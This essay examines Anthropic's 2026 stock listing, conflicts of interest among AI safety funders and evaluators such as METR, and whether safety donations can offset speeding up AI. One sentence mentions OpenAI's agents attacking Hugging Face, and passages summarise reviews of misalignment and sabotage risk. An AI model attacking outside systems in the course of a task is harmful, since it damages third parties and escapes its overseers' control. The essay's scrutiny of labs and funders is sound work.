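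In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, asked buyers to consider whether the return was "worth risking the lives of their loved ones". Amodei had warned in September that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, could outrun people's ability to control the results. Mowshowitz, who has no part in the campaign, also reads the filing as making self-improvement the core of the business plan, because Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without self-improvement. This is the most awkward fact for a buyer who hoped to fund caution, because Anthropic was raising money for what it had warned about.

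Hendrix (2026) reports in *No Bailout for the AI Bubble, Anthropic IPO Protesters Say* that protesters in New York carried signs such as "Freeze AI" on listing day. Police arrested at least four people there, and KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* reported another four at the San Francisco protest. Wilkins (2026) explains in *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* that the New York organisers objected mainly to the danger to pensions if AI shares collapse and to military uses of Anthropic's models. Someone who thinks talk of extinction is fanciful could share those objections.

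Anthropic replies that AI development is safer if a careful company is among the leading labs. It argues that other labs will build powerful AI anyway, and that a lab that trains the strongest models can study their dangers directly, show that safety measures are practical, and get governments to listen. Customers and staff may then expect the same safety measures from its rivals. Anthropic told City AM that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" (*Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*). Before ringing the opening bell, Amodei said there was a "gigantic difference" between how AI will go if companies are obsessed with safety and how it will go if they pay it little attention.

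There is some support for this. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied its safeguards to what its models could do, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within eight months. But such policies are easy to publish. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which was harder to keep, arguing that pausing would leave it behind other developers without reducing the overall risk much. *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment* describes the danger of a vicious circle in which weaker promises speed up development, which in turn leads to weaker promises. If rivals do follow Anthropic's example, they could presumably follow its decision to drop the promise too.

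The argument is therefore strongest for precautions that delay a lab only slightly. For those that cause longer delays, Anthropic now relies on rivals or governments to act too, so its best remaining contribution may be to press for laws that bind every lab. Its spending in support of Alex Bores counts in its favour. The Future of Life Institute replies that Anthropic wouldn't back a California safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions.

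### Whether the listing has changed Anthropic

There is no evidence yet that the listing has made Anthropic less careful. The shares have traded for only about two weeks, and the company weakened its main safety promise nine months before trading began. Preparing to sell shares may have encouraged that change, but Anthropic cited competition, which it would have faced as a private company too.

The listing will probably put increasing strain on Anthropic's unusual governance, as Kahn (2026) expects in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. Even Mowshowitz, who worries about AI risk, remarked that revenue growth of 45 percent in three months "was not good growth", and ordinary investors may be harder to please. They can't vote the founders out, but they can sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and to keep staff who are paid partly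 in shares. The first real test will come when Anthropic has a valuable model ready but seriously doubts its safety, and has to decide whether to hold it back and accept weaker quarterly results.

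## Funders of AI safety who own shares in an AI company

When Anthropic's share price rises, some of its first investors can spend more on making AI safe. Their money also supports many of the people who judge whether Anthropic is being careful. These funders have a conflict of interest, which is a secondary interest that could sway their judgement. A judge who owns shares in a company that appears in her court has a conflict even if she would rule the same way without them, so pointing one out doesn't accuse anyone of dishonesty. But funders may cite their later safety giving in their own defence, and that giving does less good if their shares influence who gets the money or what recipients are willing to say.

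### Who holds the shares

| Funder | Anthropic shares | Giving to AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Bought in 2021, moved to a non-profit in early 2025 | The largest source of Coefficient Giving's money |
| Jaan Tallinn | Bought in 2021 and 2022 | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Sam Bankman-Fried | Bought in the round announced in April 2022, sold by FTX's bankruptcy managers | Ended when FTX collapsed in 2022 |
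| Anthropic's founders and staff | Still own large stakes | Mostly promised, not yet given |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, including global health and animal welfare, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). It has conceded that it holds "a concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety. Groups it turns down have few other places to apply, and Tallinn, one of the obvious alternatives, owns Anthropic shares too.

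People at Anthropic may soon become larger donors than any of these. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calculated that the seven co-founders' pledge to donate 80 percent of their wealth was worth about $38 billion in February 2026, when the company's valuation was a quarter of its level at the listing.

Other charitable investors have sought a stake in Anthropic. When FTX's shares in the company came up for sale, Mike Kubzansky, who runs the philanthropic investor Omidyar Network, immediately phoned the president of the $16 billion Ford Foundation and then nearly a dozen others, according to ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. The idea was to give Anthropic an owner who cared about the company's effects as well as its returns.

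### The Moskovitz–Tuna stake

In November 2025 Forbes estimated the couple's stake at $500 million. Tuna said they had moved it to a non-profit to put any large return back into philanthropy and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". A year later their spokesman declined to name the non-profit, according to the New York Times article that Jacobine reposted. Outsiders can't properly judge a conflict of interest without knowing who owns the shares.

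Others have published their own figures. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, wrote on X in September that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, held the shares, which were worth more than $7.7 billion and made up most of its portfolio. He concluded that METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was "on Anthropic's payroll".

The published tax figures don't establish that Good Ventures owns any Anthropic shares. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* has summaries only up to June 2024, before the transfer, and they don't list individual investments. The foundation then had assets of $7.94 billion, or $7.76 billion after debts. Bass's figure is close to that net total, so he may have mistaken the foundation's net assets for the value of one holding, or he may have calculated it from Anthropic's share price. The foundation's return for the year to June 2025 should settle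 the question, because private foundations have to itemise their investments.

The estimate of $7.7 billion for the stake is plausible. If Forbes based its $500 million figure on Anthropic's March 2025 valuation of $61.5 billion, the couple owned about 0.8 percent of the company, which would have been worth $12 billion at the listing. If Forbes used the September 2025 valuation of $183 billion, they owned about 0.3 percent, which would have been worth $4 billion. Both results are somewhat too high because Anthropic has issued new shares since then.

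The claim about the portfolio is weaker. Forbes put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion in November 2025. Even if that figure counted the Anthropic shares at $500 million and they had grown to $7.7 billion, with everything else unchanged, they would make up about 45 percent of the new total of $17.2 billion. Moskovitz had another $11 billion of his own. If Anthropic failed, the couple could still fund AI safety for many years.

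Good Ventures may have another link to Anthropic. Its directors in 2024 were Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan. The investment firm ICONIQ, which led Anthropic's September 2025 funding round, has a partner also named Divesh Makan. He praised Anthropic's "values" in an announcement of the round carried by Goldman Sachs. If he is the same man, one of the foundation's three directors has a professional interest in Anthropic, whatever the foundation itself owns.

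### What giving the shares away changes

The transfer means that Moskovitz and Tuna can't spend the gains on themselves. This is a real sacrifice, but it removed only a small part of their conflict of interest, because they already planned to give away most of their fortune. Their main financial interest in Anthropic was probably always that its success would give them more to donate, and the transfer doesn't change that.

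Suppose the non-profit's stake is worth $8 billion and Congress considers a strict safety law that would cut Anthropic's value by a quarter. The non-profit would lose $2 billion, as much as Coefficient plans to give away in 2026. A funder who cares only about safety should still support the law if it would do more good than $2 billion of grants. But nobody can measure either benefit well, and a funder could easily overrate the grants. Because the money would go to charity, the funder might also feel no shame in opposing the law, even if they would be ashamed to oppose it for personal profit.

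### How the shares could affect safety work

A funder has most influence when it chooses whom to fund. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. She has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer expects groups like hers to get little of the money from Anthropic's shares, and groups that test models or design workable rules to get a lot.

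Elmore's accusation is hard to prove, because a funder with no shares might also think a pause unwise. Moskovitz said in 2025 that he didn't share the aims of people who wanted one. The shares could still have an effect without anyone deciding to protect their value. If grant-makers who think well of Anthropic are more likely to fund people who agree with them, the field will slowly fill with people who sincerely hold that view.

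Grantees may also hold back criticism. A researcher who needs another grant next year might soften a sentence about Anthropic even if the funder would have welcomed the criticism. Such self-censorship leaves no evidence, and the prospect of gifts from Anthropic's staff adds to the temptation. Anthropic requires the outside bodies that review its safety claims to have no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of its safety policy, has acknowledged that its employees could become a major source of donations for the same kinds of non-profit. A reviewer who hopes for such a donation may still meet Anthropic's requirement.

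Karnofsky's career shows how closely funders and labs are connected. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, and his friends and future wife worked at OpenAI around the time of the 2017 grant. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2024), he wrote that his wife, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, was not selling her shares. He said that the decision was hers, that the shares carried important votes, and that he couldn't claim to be impartial about her company even if she sold them all. He called this a "significant conflict of interest that isn't going away" and said his new job gave him no authority over grants. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic then hired him. In October 2025 he was one of the four main writers of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which concluded that the company's models posed a very low risk of sabotage.

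Joe Carlsmith made a similar move in November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help design the character of its models. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led research into how soon and how dangerously AI might transform the world. He explained his decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He showed the essay to both organisations' communications staff before publishing it, but stressed that he spoke only for himself.

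Both men may well make Anthropic safer, and few other employers can use what they know. But there are two problems that selling shares would not solve. A grant-maker who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to make enemies there, and researchers outside the company may find it awkward to criticise work by someone who once approved their grants.

### Evidence from medicine and from a jar of coins

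Funding bias has been studied far more thoroughly in medicine than in AI. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared drug and medical device studies by who paid for them. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were 1.27 times as likely to report that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The first ratio means that if 50 percent of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 percent of sponsored studies would.

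The sponsored studies did not score worse on standard checks of quality, including how they assigned patients to treatments. The bias probably came from choices those checks miss, such as comparing a new drug with a weak alternative. Safety researchers have at least as many such choices, since there is no agreed way to test whether an AI model is trustworthy. But a drug company pays for tests of its own product, while Coefficient is a separate organisation that says it wants AI to be safe. Any bias from its main donors' shares is likely to be smaller than the one Lundh and colleagues found.

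Disclosing such conflicts, the usual remedy, can make them worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked volunteers to guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely suggested a figure to each volunteer. Some advisers earned more if the volunteer guessed accurately, and others if the volunteer guessed high.

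| How advisers earned money | Average advice | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| From accurate guesses | $16.48 | $14.21 |
| From high guesses, volunteers not told | $20.16 | $16.81 |
| From high guesses, volunteers told | $24.16 | $18.14 |

Advisers exaggerated more when volunteers knew about the incentive. They may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the volunteers had been warned, or they may have raised their figures because they expected the volunteers to discount them. The volunteers did discount the advice, but not by enough, and they earned less than volunteers who did not know about the incentive.

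This was one laboratory experiment with small sums, and its advisers had no reputation to lose. A foundation, by contrast, makes grants for decades, and critics can look up what it owns. Still, the result suggests that disclosing a financial interest at the end of an article may not be enough to solve the problem.

### How critical the safety groups are

Money from Anthropic's shares has not stopped the AI safety field from criticising the company. Transformer published its account of the conflict while Coefficient was its primary funder, and disclosed this in the article. The Center for AI Safety, which organised the MisAnthropic Statement, received about $5 million from Open Philanthropy in 2022. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, listed nine ways in which Anthropic had fallen short of its principles, including a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state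 AI laws. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended the company's record but thanked Calvin for the scrutiny and admitted some mistakes.

METR is a harder case because Anthropic relies on it to check claims that the public can't check. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major risk decisions, and that it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. This policy contradicts Bass's remark about the payroll, but it wouldn't rule out a grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares.

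METR has criticised Anthropic repeatedly in 2026. In February the company argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. In October Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes agreed that the risk from misaligned models was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold for automated research.

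A reviewer on the company's payroll would be unlikely to write this. But METR agreed in both autumn reviews that the current danger was low. That conclusion matters most to Anthropic's business, though it may also be true. A harder test of METR's independence would come if its staff ever concluded that Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model.

Anthropic's control over information is probably a bigger threat to METR's independence than anyone's shares. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That worry is legitimate in a race, but the redactions mean readers have to trust METR's judgement.

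METR does have unusually close access, which Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, three weeks before that assessment appeared. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that six METR staff now have office space and almost the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic has no veto over their published risk analysis. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the company can withdraw this access at any time. Gyges also points out that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR works from a building that hosts some lab employees, ties that might require an accountant to give up an audit.

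### Remedies

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, but Moskovitz and Tuna haven't yet disclosed enough about their stake. They could name the non-profit that holds the shares, publish how many it holds and state who decides when to sell. The coin experiment suggests that disclosure wouldn't be enough by itself, but outsiders need it to check any other remedy.

Recusal means that a person with a conflict of interest takes no part in the decision. It works well when one grant-maker is married to someone at a lab and a colleague can decide instead, but badly when the conflict belongs to the donor whose money all the grant-makers are distributing. A foundation could address this by giving a fixed sum to an independent committee, which would choose grants to groups that evaluate or oppose Anthropic. The donors would have to give up the power to reclaim the money or replace the committee.

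The non-profit could promise to sell its shares on a fixed schedule, whatever the price. For example, it could sell an eighth of its original holding every three months, so that all of it would be sold after two years. Nobody could then accuse it of delaying an awkward grant until it had sold at a good price. Karnofsky's worry about losing votes matters little here, because the founders' special share now carries more votes than all the ordinary shares combined.

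Good Ventures has sold assets on this scale before. It sold $2.0 billion of listed securities in the year to June 2023, according to its *Return of Private Foundation*. Even a foundation built on one company's shares can sell all of them. The Information (2026) reported that the Gates Foundation Trust sold its last Microsoft shares, worth about $3 billion, in early 2026. But a sale ends only the financial conflict, while the friendships, the job offers and the hope of gifts from Anthropic's staff remain.

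The most complete remedy is for people who own no AI shares to provide some of the money. Coefficient has asked for more funders to correct its "blind spots". Donors without AI shares may be hard to find, since many of the richest potential donors made their money in technology and an ordinary index fund now contains several AI companies. But a small holding in a broad fund matters much less than a concentrated stake, because a fall in Anthropic's price would barely change the fund holder's donation budget.

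Governments could also fund safety work, but Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, says their AI safety institutes have struggled to keep staff. Safety groups depend heavily on philanthropy, which sometimes creates conflicts of interest. Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in November 2025, was one of two organisations that OpenAI asked to analyse its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Coefficient, Redwood's largest known backer, gets most of its money from a couple whose non-profit may gain if customers leave OpenAI for Anthropic. There is no sign that Redwood treated OpenAI unfairly, but such a conflict could make a reviewer too harsh on one lab as well as too gentle with another.

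## Can safety donations make up for helping to speed up AI?

Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic and have also funded a large part of the world's AI safety research. If their investments sped up a dangerous race, they could argue that their donations cancel the harm. Philosophers have developed most of the theory of this kind of moral offsetting by writing about carbon emissions.

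### Catching the brick

An airline passenger can offset her share of a flight's carbon dioxide emissions by paying for trees that will absorb the same amount. The philosopher John Broome argued in 2012 that such a passenger wrongs nobody: "If you successfully offset all your emissions, you do no harm by emissions."

In *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, John, Askell and Wilkinson quote Broome and disagree with him. They imagine that Hiroki drops a brick above Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he prevents the harm. If it breaks her foot and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her, but he has still wronged her. He could also give money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, or to UNICEF. Either donation would do some good but wouldn't help Gemma. They argue that, on most moral theories, only catching the brick can make dropping it permissible.

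Planting trees to offset a flight may not be like catching the brick, because weather is so chaotic that a flight in one place and new trees in another will change where storms strike decades later, and some people will die who would otherwise have lived. Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply that we should judge offsetting by the risk each person faces, given the evidence available at the time. If a lottery decides who will suffer some harm, someone who shakes the bag before the draw will probably change who the victim is without making anyone's chances worse.

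John and colleagues think Barry and Cullity's account excuses too much. They describe a mercenary who fires into the air so that her bullets will fall on a crowd of civilians, then has second thoughts and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd. Each civilian's chance of dying may be no higher than before she fired, yet she has clearly done wrong. But that is partly because she set out to kill people. Critics accuse AI funders of recklessness, which is about risk rather than intent to kill, so Barry and Cullity's account fits funders better than it fits the mercenary.

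### Four conditions for an offset

To cancel a risk, a donation must be additional, large enough, in time, and of benefit to the people whom the donor endangered.

Additionality means that the good deed would not have happened anyway. Berkey retells a case in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* in which a town hires a man to remove 100 units of toxin from its river. He removes them, then takes out his motorboat and releases another 100. He can't count the cleaning as an offset, because he already owed it to the town. Moskovitz and Tuna already planned to give away most of their fortune, so their ordinary grants can't offset their investment in Anthropic. At most, they can offset it with the extra giving that their Anthropic shares pay for. Even that may not count if people who profit from a wrong already owe their gains to others.

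The donation must also lower the risk by at least as much as the investment raised it. Foerster suggests in *Moral Offsetting* that an equal reduction may not be enough. The moral reason for the good deed might have to be two or three times as strong as the reason against the bad one.

Delay in offsetting harm matters far more for AI than for carbon. Broome estimated that one person's lifetime emissions shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. Barry and Cullity calculate that someone who offsets those emissions a year late still shortens others' lives by about four hours. The remaining harm is so small because the emissions would otherwise stay in the air for more than a thousand years. The most dangerous period for AI, however, may last only a few years. If the added risk is spread evenly over five years and the safety money arrives a year late, a fifth of that risk remains,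 and the money can't prevent a catastrophe that has already happened.

Safety donations do best on the last condition, that they protect the same people the investor endangered. In Barry and Cullity's example, a boater named Greg pollutes one river and cleans another, so he endangers one town and protects a different one. But if the danger is an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, work that makes it less likely protects everyone the investor endangered. The match is worse for smaller harms, since a person who loses a job to AI gains little from research on controlling superintelligence.

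Barry and Cullity add a restriction that would deny donors credit for some of the most useful gifts. Suppose a boater pays his neighbour Ned to cancel a boat trip, then releases as much toxin as Ned would have. The river is no dirtier than it would have been, but Barry and Cullity give the boater no credit, because he has only taken Ned's place. By the same reasoning, an AI investor would earn no credit for funding a campaign that persuades a rival lab to slow down.

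Berkey shows that Barry and Cullity's rule can forbid the option that protects people better. Suppose the river already holds 1,000 units of toxin, and the boater and Ned would each add 100. The boater can spend $100 on removing 100 units, which leaves 1,100, or he can spend $50 on stopping Ned and $50 on removing 50 units, which leaves 1,050. The rule permits the first plan but forbids the second, though the second is better for everyone downstream. Berkey would require the boater to spend at least what it costs to remove his own 100 units, in whatever way protects people most. This is a better rule for AI, where a law that slows every lab might protect people more than any research grant.

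Berkey's rule is also stricter in that it forbids boating if nobody has invented a toxin extractor, however much the boaters pay Ned. No lab has solved alignment yet, so the most an investor can buy today is research that may find a way to remove the risk.

### When the gains pay for the gift

Many AI investors would be donating money they made from AI. Foerster counts a good deed as an offset only if the donor could have done it without the bad one. Moskovitz could have donated without AI money, since he was already rich from Facebook. Anthropic's founders mostly could not, because their fortunes consist of Anthropic shares.

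John and colleagues doubt that the second kind of case is offsetting, and would call it choosing the lesser evil. The founders would have to show that building the company and giving away the proceeds was better than never building it, which is harder than showing that a donation does good. Tallinn's policy of investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety needs a similar defence, at least for the part of his giving that he couldn't have afforded otherwise.

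### The money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic and people at the company have promised or set aside stock worth about $248 billion at the offer price of $83 a share.

| Source | Value at $83 a share | When the money can move | Earmarked for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion | Partly from about May 2027, fully by 18 November 2027 | Nothing |
| Public Benefit Fund, 846.8 million shares | $70 billion | No timetable | Nothing announced |
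| Employees' pledges and the company's match | About $66 billion | Mostly by mid-May 2027 | Unknown |

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain. Anthropic's prospectus calls the founders' promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with the amounts, dates and recipients undecided (Canelakes, 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe" (quoted in Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

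Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, traces the pledge to Dario Amodei's January essay, in which he worried about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Amodei did not present the pledge as a way to fund safety work. Giving money away is a sensible answer to inequality, but it reduces the risk of catastrophe only if some of the money goes to work on that risk.

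Anthropic announced the Public Benefit Fund in October, a month before its listing and amid growing public hostility to AI (Rao, 2026, *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*). The fund holds 5 percent of the company, and the board may add another 2 percent each time Anthropic's value rises by half. It could support non-profits or give money directly to particular groups, for example to help workers affected by AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that the company had not said who would oversee the fund. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so the shares haven't yet left the company's control.

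Employees have more freedom. The company matches the shares that about half of them pledge to charity, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. But many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. The main restriction lasts up to 180 days from the listing, though it may end early after the company's first-quarter results. Even once employees can give their shares to a donor-advised fund, the fund has no deadline for passing the money on to a working charity.

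Charities in many fields hope for a share. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has arranged a larger supply of mobile phones so it can reach more recipients, according to Pollard. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on wild animal welfare, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. Coefficient Giving has raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion. GiveWell directs money mainly to global health.

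Anthropic's gifts show how small the share for safety could be. Canelakes lists $200 million for studying and addressing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that helps non-profits use AI, $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area and $40 million for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Only the last, 9 percent of the total, is mainly for making AI safer, and Canelakes classes it as political spending, not charity. These figures exclude the company's spending on its own safety research.

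Giving to the poor may still be the better use of the money. *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged*, also by Berkey, argues that someone who has endangered well-off people has a special reason to help them, but that the reason to save poor people from malaria can be stronger. *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022) defends the opposite priority, arguing that a duty owed to particular people is stronger than a general reason to do good. Berkey's argument applies less well to AI, because a catastrophe would kill the poor too. In any case, buying malaria nets does not offset the risk an employee has created from AI, admirable as the donation is.

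### What two weeks might cost

Suppose an investment brings a dangerous AI system forward by two weeks, and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent. Suppose also that ten more years of preparation would halve that chance at a steady rate. Five percentage points spread over 520 weeks is about 0.01 points a week, so losing two weeks adds about 0.02 points to the risk. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, that is roughly 1.5 million deaths on average.

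The investor then gives to AI safety. If another $10 billion of well-spent donations would remove a tenth of the risk, or 1 percentage point, then $100 million removes 0.01 points. The investor breaks even by giving about $190 million. If half of that money would have gone to AI safety anyway, the amount needed doubles to $380 million.

People who work on AI disagree enormously about the overall risk, but that disagreement may matter less here than it seems. If the risk is 25 percent, the top of Amodei's range, each lost week does two and a half times as much harm. If $10 billion still removes a tenth of the risk, each dollar also does two and a half times as much good, so offsetting a lost week still costs $190 million. The cost is the same at 1 percent, because it depends mainly on how much extra time and extra money would each help. Nobody has measured either, so the ranges below are only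 illustrative.

| Extra time needed to halve the risk | $10 billion removes half the risk | $10 billion removes a tenth | $10 billion removes a hundredth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $190 million | $960 million | $9.6 billion |
| 10 years | $38 million | $190 million | $1.9 billion |
| 50 years | $8 million | $38 million | $380 million |

The highest price is more than a thousand times the lowest, and some people would reject the whole table. They might think that a delay would have let a careless rival take the lead, so the investment made the world safer and there is nothing to offset. Or they might think that most safety research ends up helping labs sell stronger models, so no amount of it can make up for speeding up AI by two weeks.

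On the middle assumptions, Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI may have sped up the race by ten days, which would cost about $140 million to offset. Open Philanthropy has since given large sums to AI safety, but it existed to give money away, so to count those grants as an offset, it would have to show which ones it would not have made anyway.

When donors claim to have offset the risk they added by helping to speed up AI, outsiders can check how much they gave, whether they gave more than before, and whether the recipients spent the money before the dangerous system came out. They can't check how much the donations reduced the risk. The absence of a catastrophe proves very little, since at a risk of 10 percent the world would probably have escaped anyway. Evidence can therefore show that a claim is false, for instance because the money was still in a donor-advised fund when the system came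 out, but it can't show that a claim is true.

The best evidence would come from gifts with a visible effect on timing. If a donor pays for an independent test that leads a lab to hold back a dangerous model for two weeks, we can compare that delay with the time by which the donor helped speed up AI, without having to agree on what a week is worth.

### Objections to the whole idea

Neil Levy points out in a 2015 blog post, also called *Moral Offsetting*, that carbon offsets involve a single measurable quantity, while nobody knows how large a donation would match a given wrong. In principle, the harm from speeding up AI and the benefit of safety donations can both be measured as changes in the probability of catastrophe. But those changes are hard to estimate, which gives donors a reason to give well above the middle figure. A donor who gives exactly the $190 million required on the middle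 assumptions has quite possibly given too little.

Donating a lab's shares creates a conflict of interest and makes the size of the gift depend on the lab's success. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $87.64 two trading days later. Canelakes calculates that the fund, the employees' pledges and the match together lost $12 billion of value between early trading on the first day and that close. The harm from speeding up AI doesn't shrink when the share price falls, just as it didn't shrink when FTX collapsed and Sam Bankman-Fried's giving stopped.

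Shareholders can reply that their shares will be worth most if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work will need the money. That is true in some futures, but in others Anthropic speeds up its rivals and then loses to them, leaving its shareholders with a more dangerous world and little to give. A donor who wants to guarantee an offset should promise a sum of money instead of a number of shares.

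The most serious objection to offsetting is that it would license people to do harm if they could afford it. John and colleagues turn this into a proof. They imagine a series of wrong acts, from the trivial to the monstrous, each only slightly worse than the last. If a gift to strangers can excuse the first act, and each slightly worse act needs only a larger gift, then a large enough gift can excuse any act in the series. That would include the act of their character Marvin, who burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety in poor countries. To avoid this conclusion, we must either pick an arbitrary point at which gifts stop working or deny that such gifts ever make a wrong permissible.

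The proof concerns gifts that benefit someone else, so it may not apply to safety donations if they protect the same people the investment endangers. But the worry behind it remains. In *Axiology, Morality, Law*, Alexander sees the appeal of paying about $70 to offset the emissions from a flight, but thinks that nobody can offset a grave wrong. Funding a lab is more like taking the flight if the investor had good reason to think the danger was tiny. An investor who agrees with Amodei that the danger is 10 percent or more is in a much worse position, since the people at risk never agreed to accept that danger in exchange for safety donations.

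It matters when the investor decided to donate. Someone who invested in 2021 and now regrets it can't undo the investment, but donating is one of the few useful things they can still do, and it repairs some of the damage. Someone who plans to buy new shares in 2027 and donate the profit can still choose not to buy them. Because they are using the donation to justify damage they haven't yet caused, we should ask for much stronger evidence that it will make up for the harm.

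### Giving when it cancels nothing

Investors should donate to AI safety even if their donations can't make up for helping to speed up AI. Baras (2022), in *Carbon Offsetting*, denies that emitting and offsetting is ever equivalent to not emitting, but still thinks people should offset. A safety grant that saves someone's life does good even if the donor remains guilty.

Donations can also make an investor less blameworthy without making the investment right. Foerster explains that this depends on the donor's motive. Suppose Jeff eats meat and gives an extra $200 a year to animal charities to make up for it. If he only wants a clean record, he deserves little credit, because his clean record isn't what makes the gift good. If he also cares about the animals, he deserves some credit, and a very large sacrifice could outweigh the blame for a modest wrong. Outsiders can't observe a funder's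 motives directly, but they can see whether the money goes to the most effective safety work or to whatever attracts the best publicity.

Foerster also describes moral triage, in which people who know they won't meet all their obligations start with those that do the most good for the least effort. A shareholder who will never give up the profits might still pay for an independent safety test. She shouldn't claim that the test excuses her, but paying for it is much better than doing nothing.

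### Selling early to give sooner

Donors have a reason to sell their shares quickly, because money given late may be useless. *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now*, an essay written before Anthropic's listing, urges shareholders to immediately sell and donate most of what they plan to give to AI safety. Technical safety research then received about $100 million a year and the whole field received hundreds of millions, only a few percent of the wealth of people who planned to give. Once those people can all sell, the best projects may have more money than they can use. A group that gets money now can also hire, learn and attract other donors, so an early gift grows in value as shares can.

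The listing has strengthened this argument. At the offer price, one percent of the employees' pledges and the company's match would be about $660 million, more than six times that yearly spending on technical research. Kumar Garg, who matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

One objection is that the shares might rise fast enough to make waiting worthwhile. One reader of the essay illustrates the choice with invented numbers. If $1 for a project now is worth as much to the donor as $1.70 for it in a year, she should wait only if she expects her shares to gain more than 70 percent in that year. But she might discover a better project in the meantime, which makes unrestricted money more valuable. If $1.40 that she can spend on anything in a year is as good as $1.70 tied to the first project, she should wait if she expects a gain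 above 40 percent.

One reader regretted putting money into a donor-advised fund after deciding that the best opportunities were groups that such a fund can't support. Another reader drew the opposite lesson, arguing that the donor had used the fund because they had postponed the decision, and that having to choose a recipient might have revealed the better options sooner.

The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, has argued for saving some money for an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* answers that donors should spend while people still have some control, and that new organisations take years to grow. But MacAskill also thinks that the best gifts today are often those that will let donors give more, and more effectively, when the crucial time comes,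 so both arguments favour building up safety groups now.

A donor can sell her shares in the lab she works for or helped to found and still invest for growth. Another reader calculated that shares in the chip maker Nvidia, bought partly with borrowed money, had returned about 120 percent a year since January 2021, though he admitted he had picked a flattering example. Buying Nvidia with the proceeds would keep her exposed to AI's growth without tying her giving to one lab's success.

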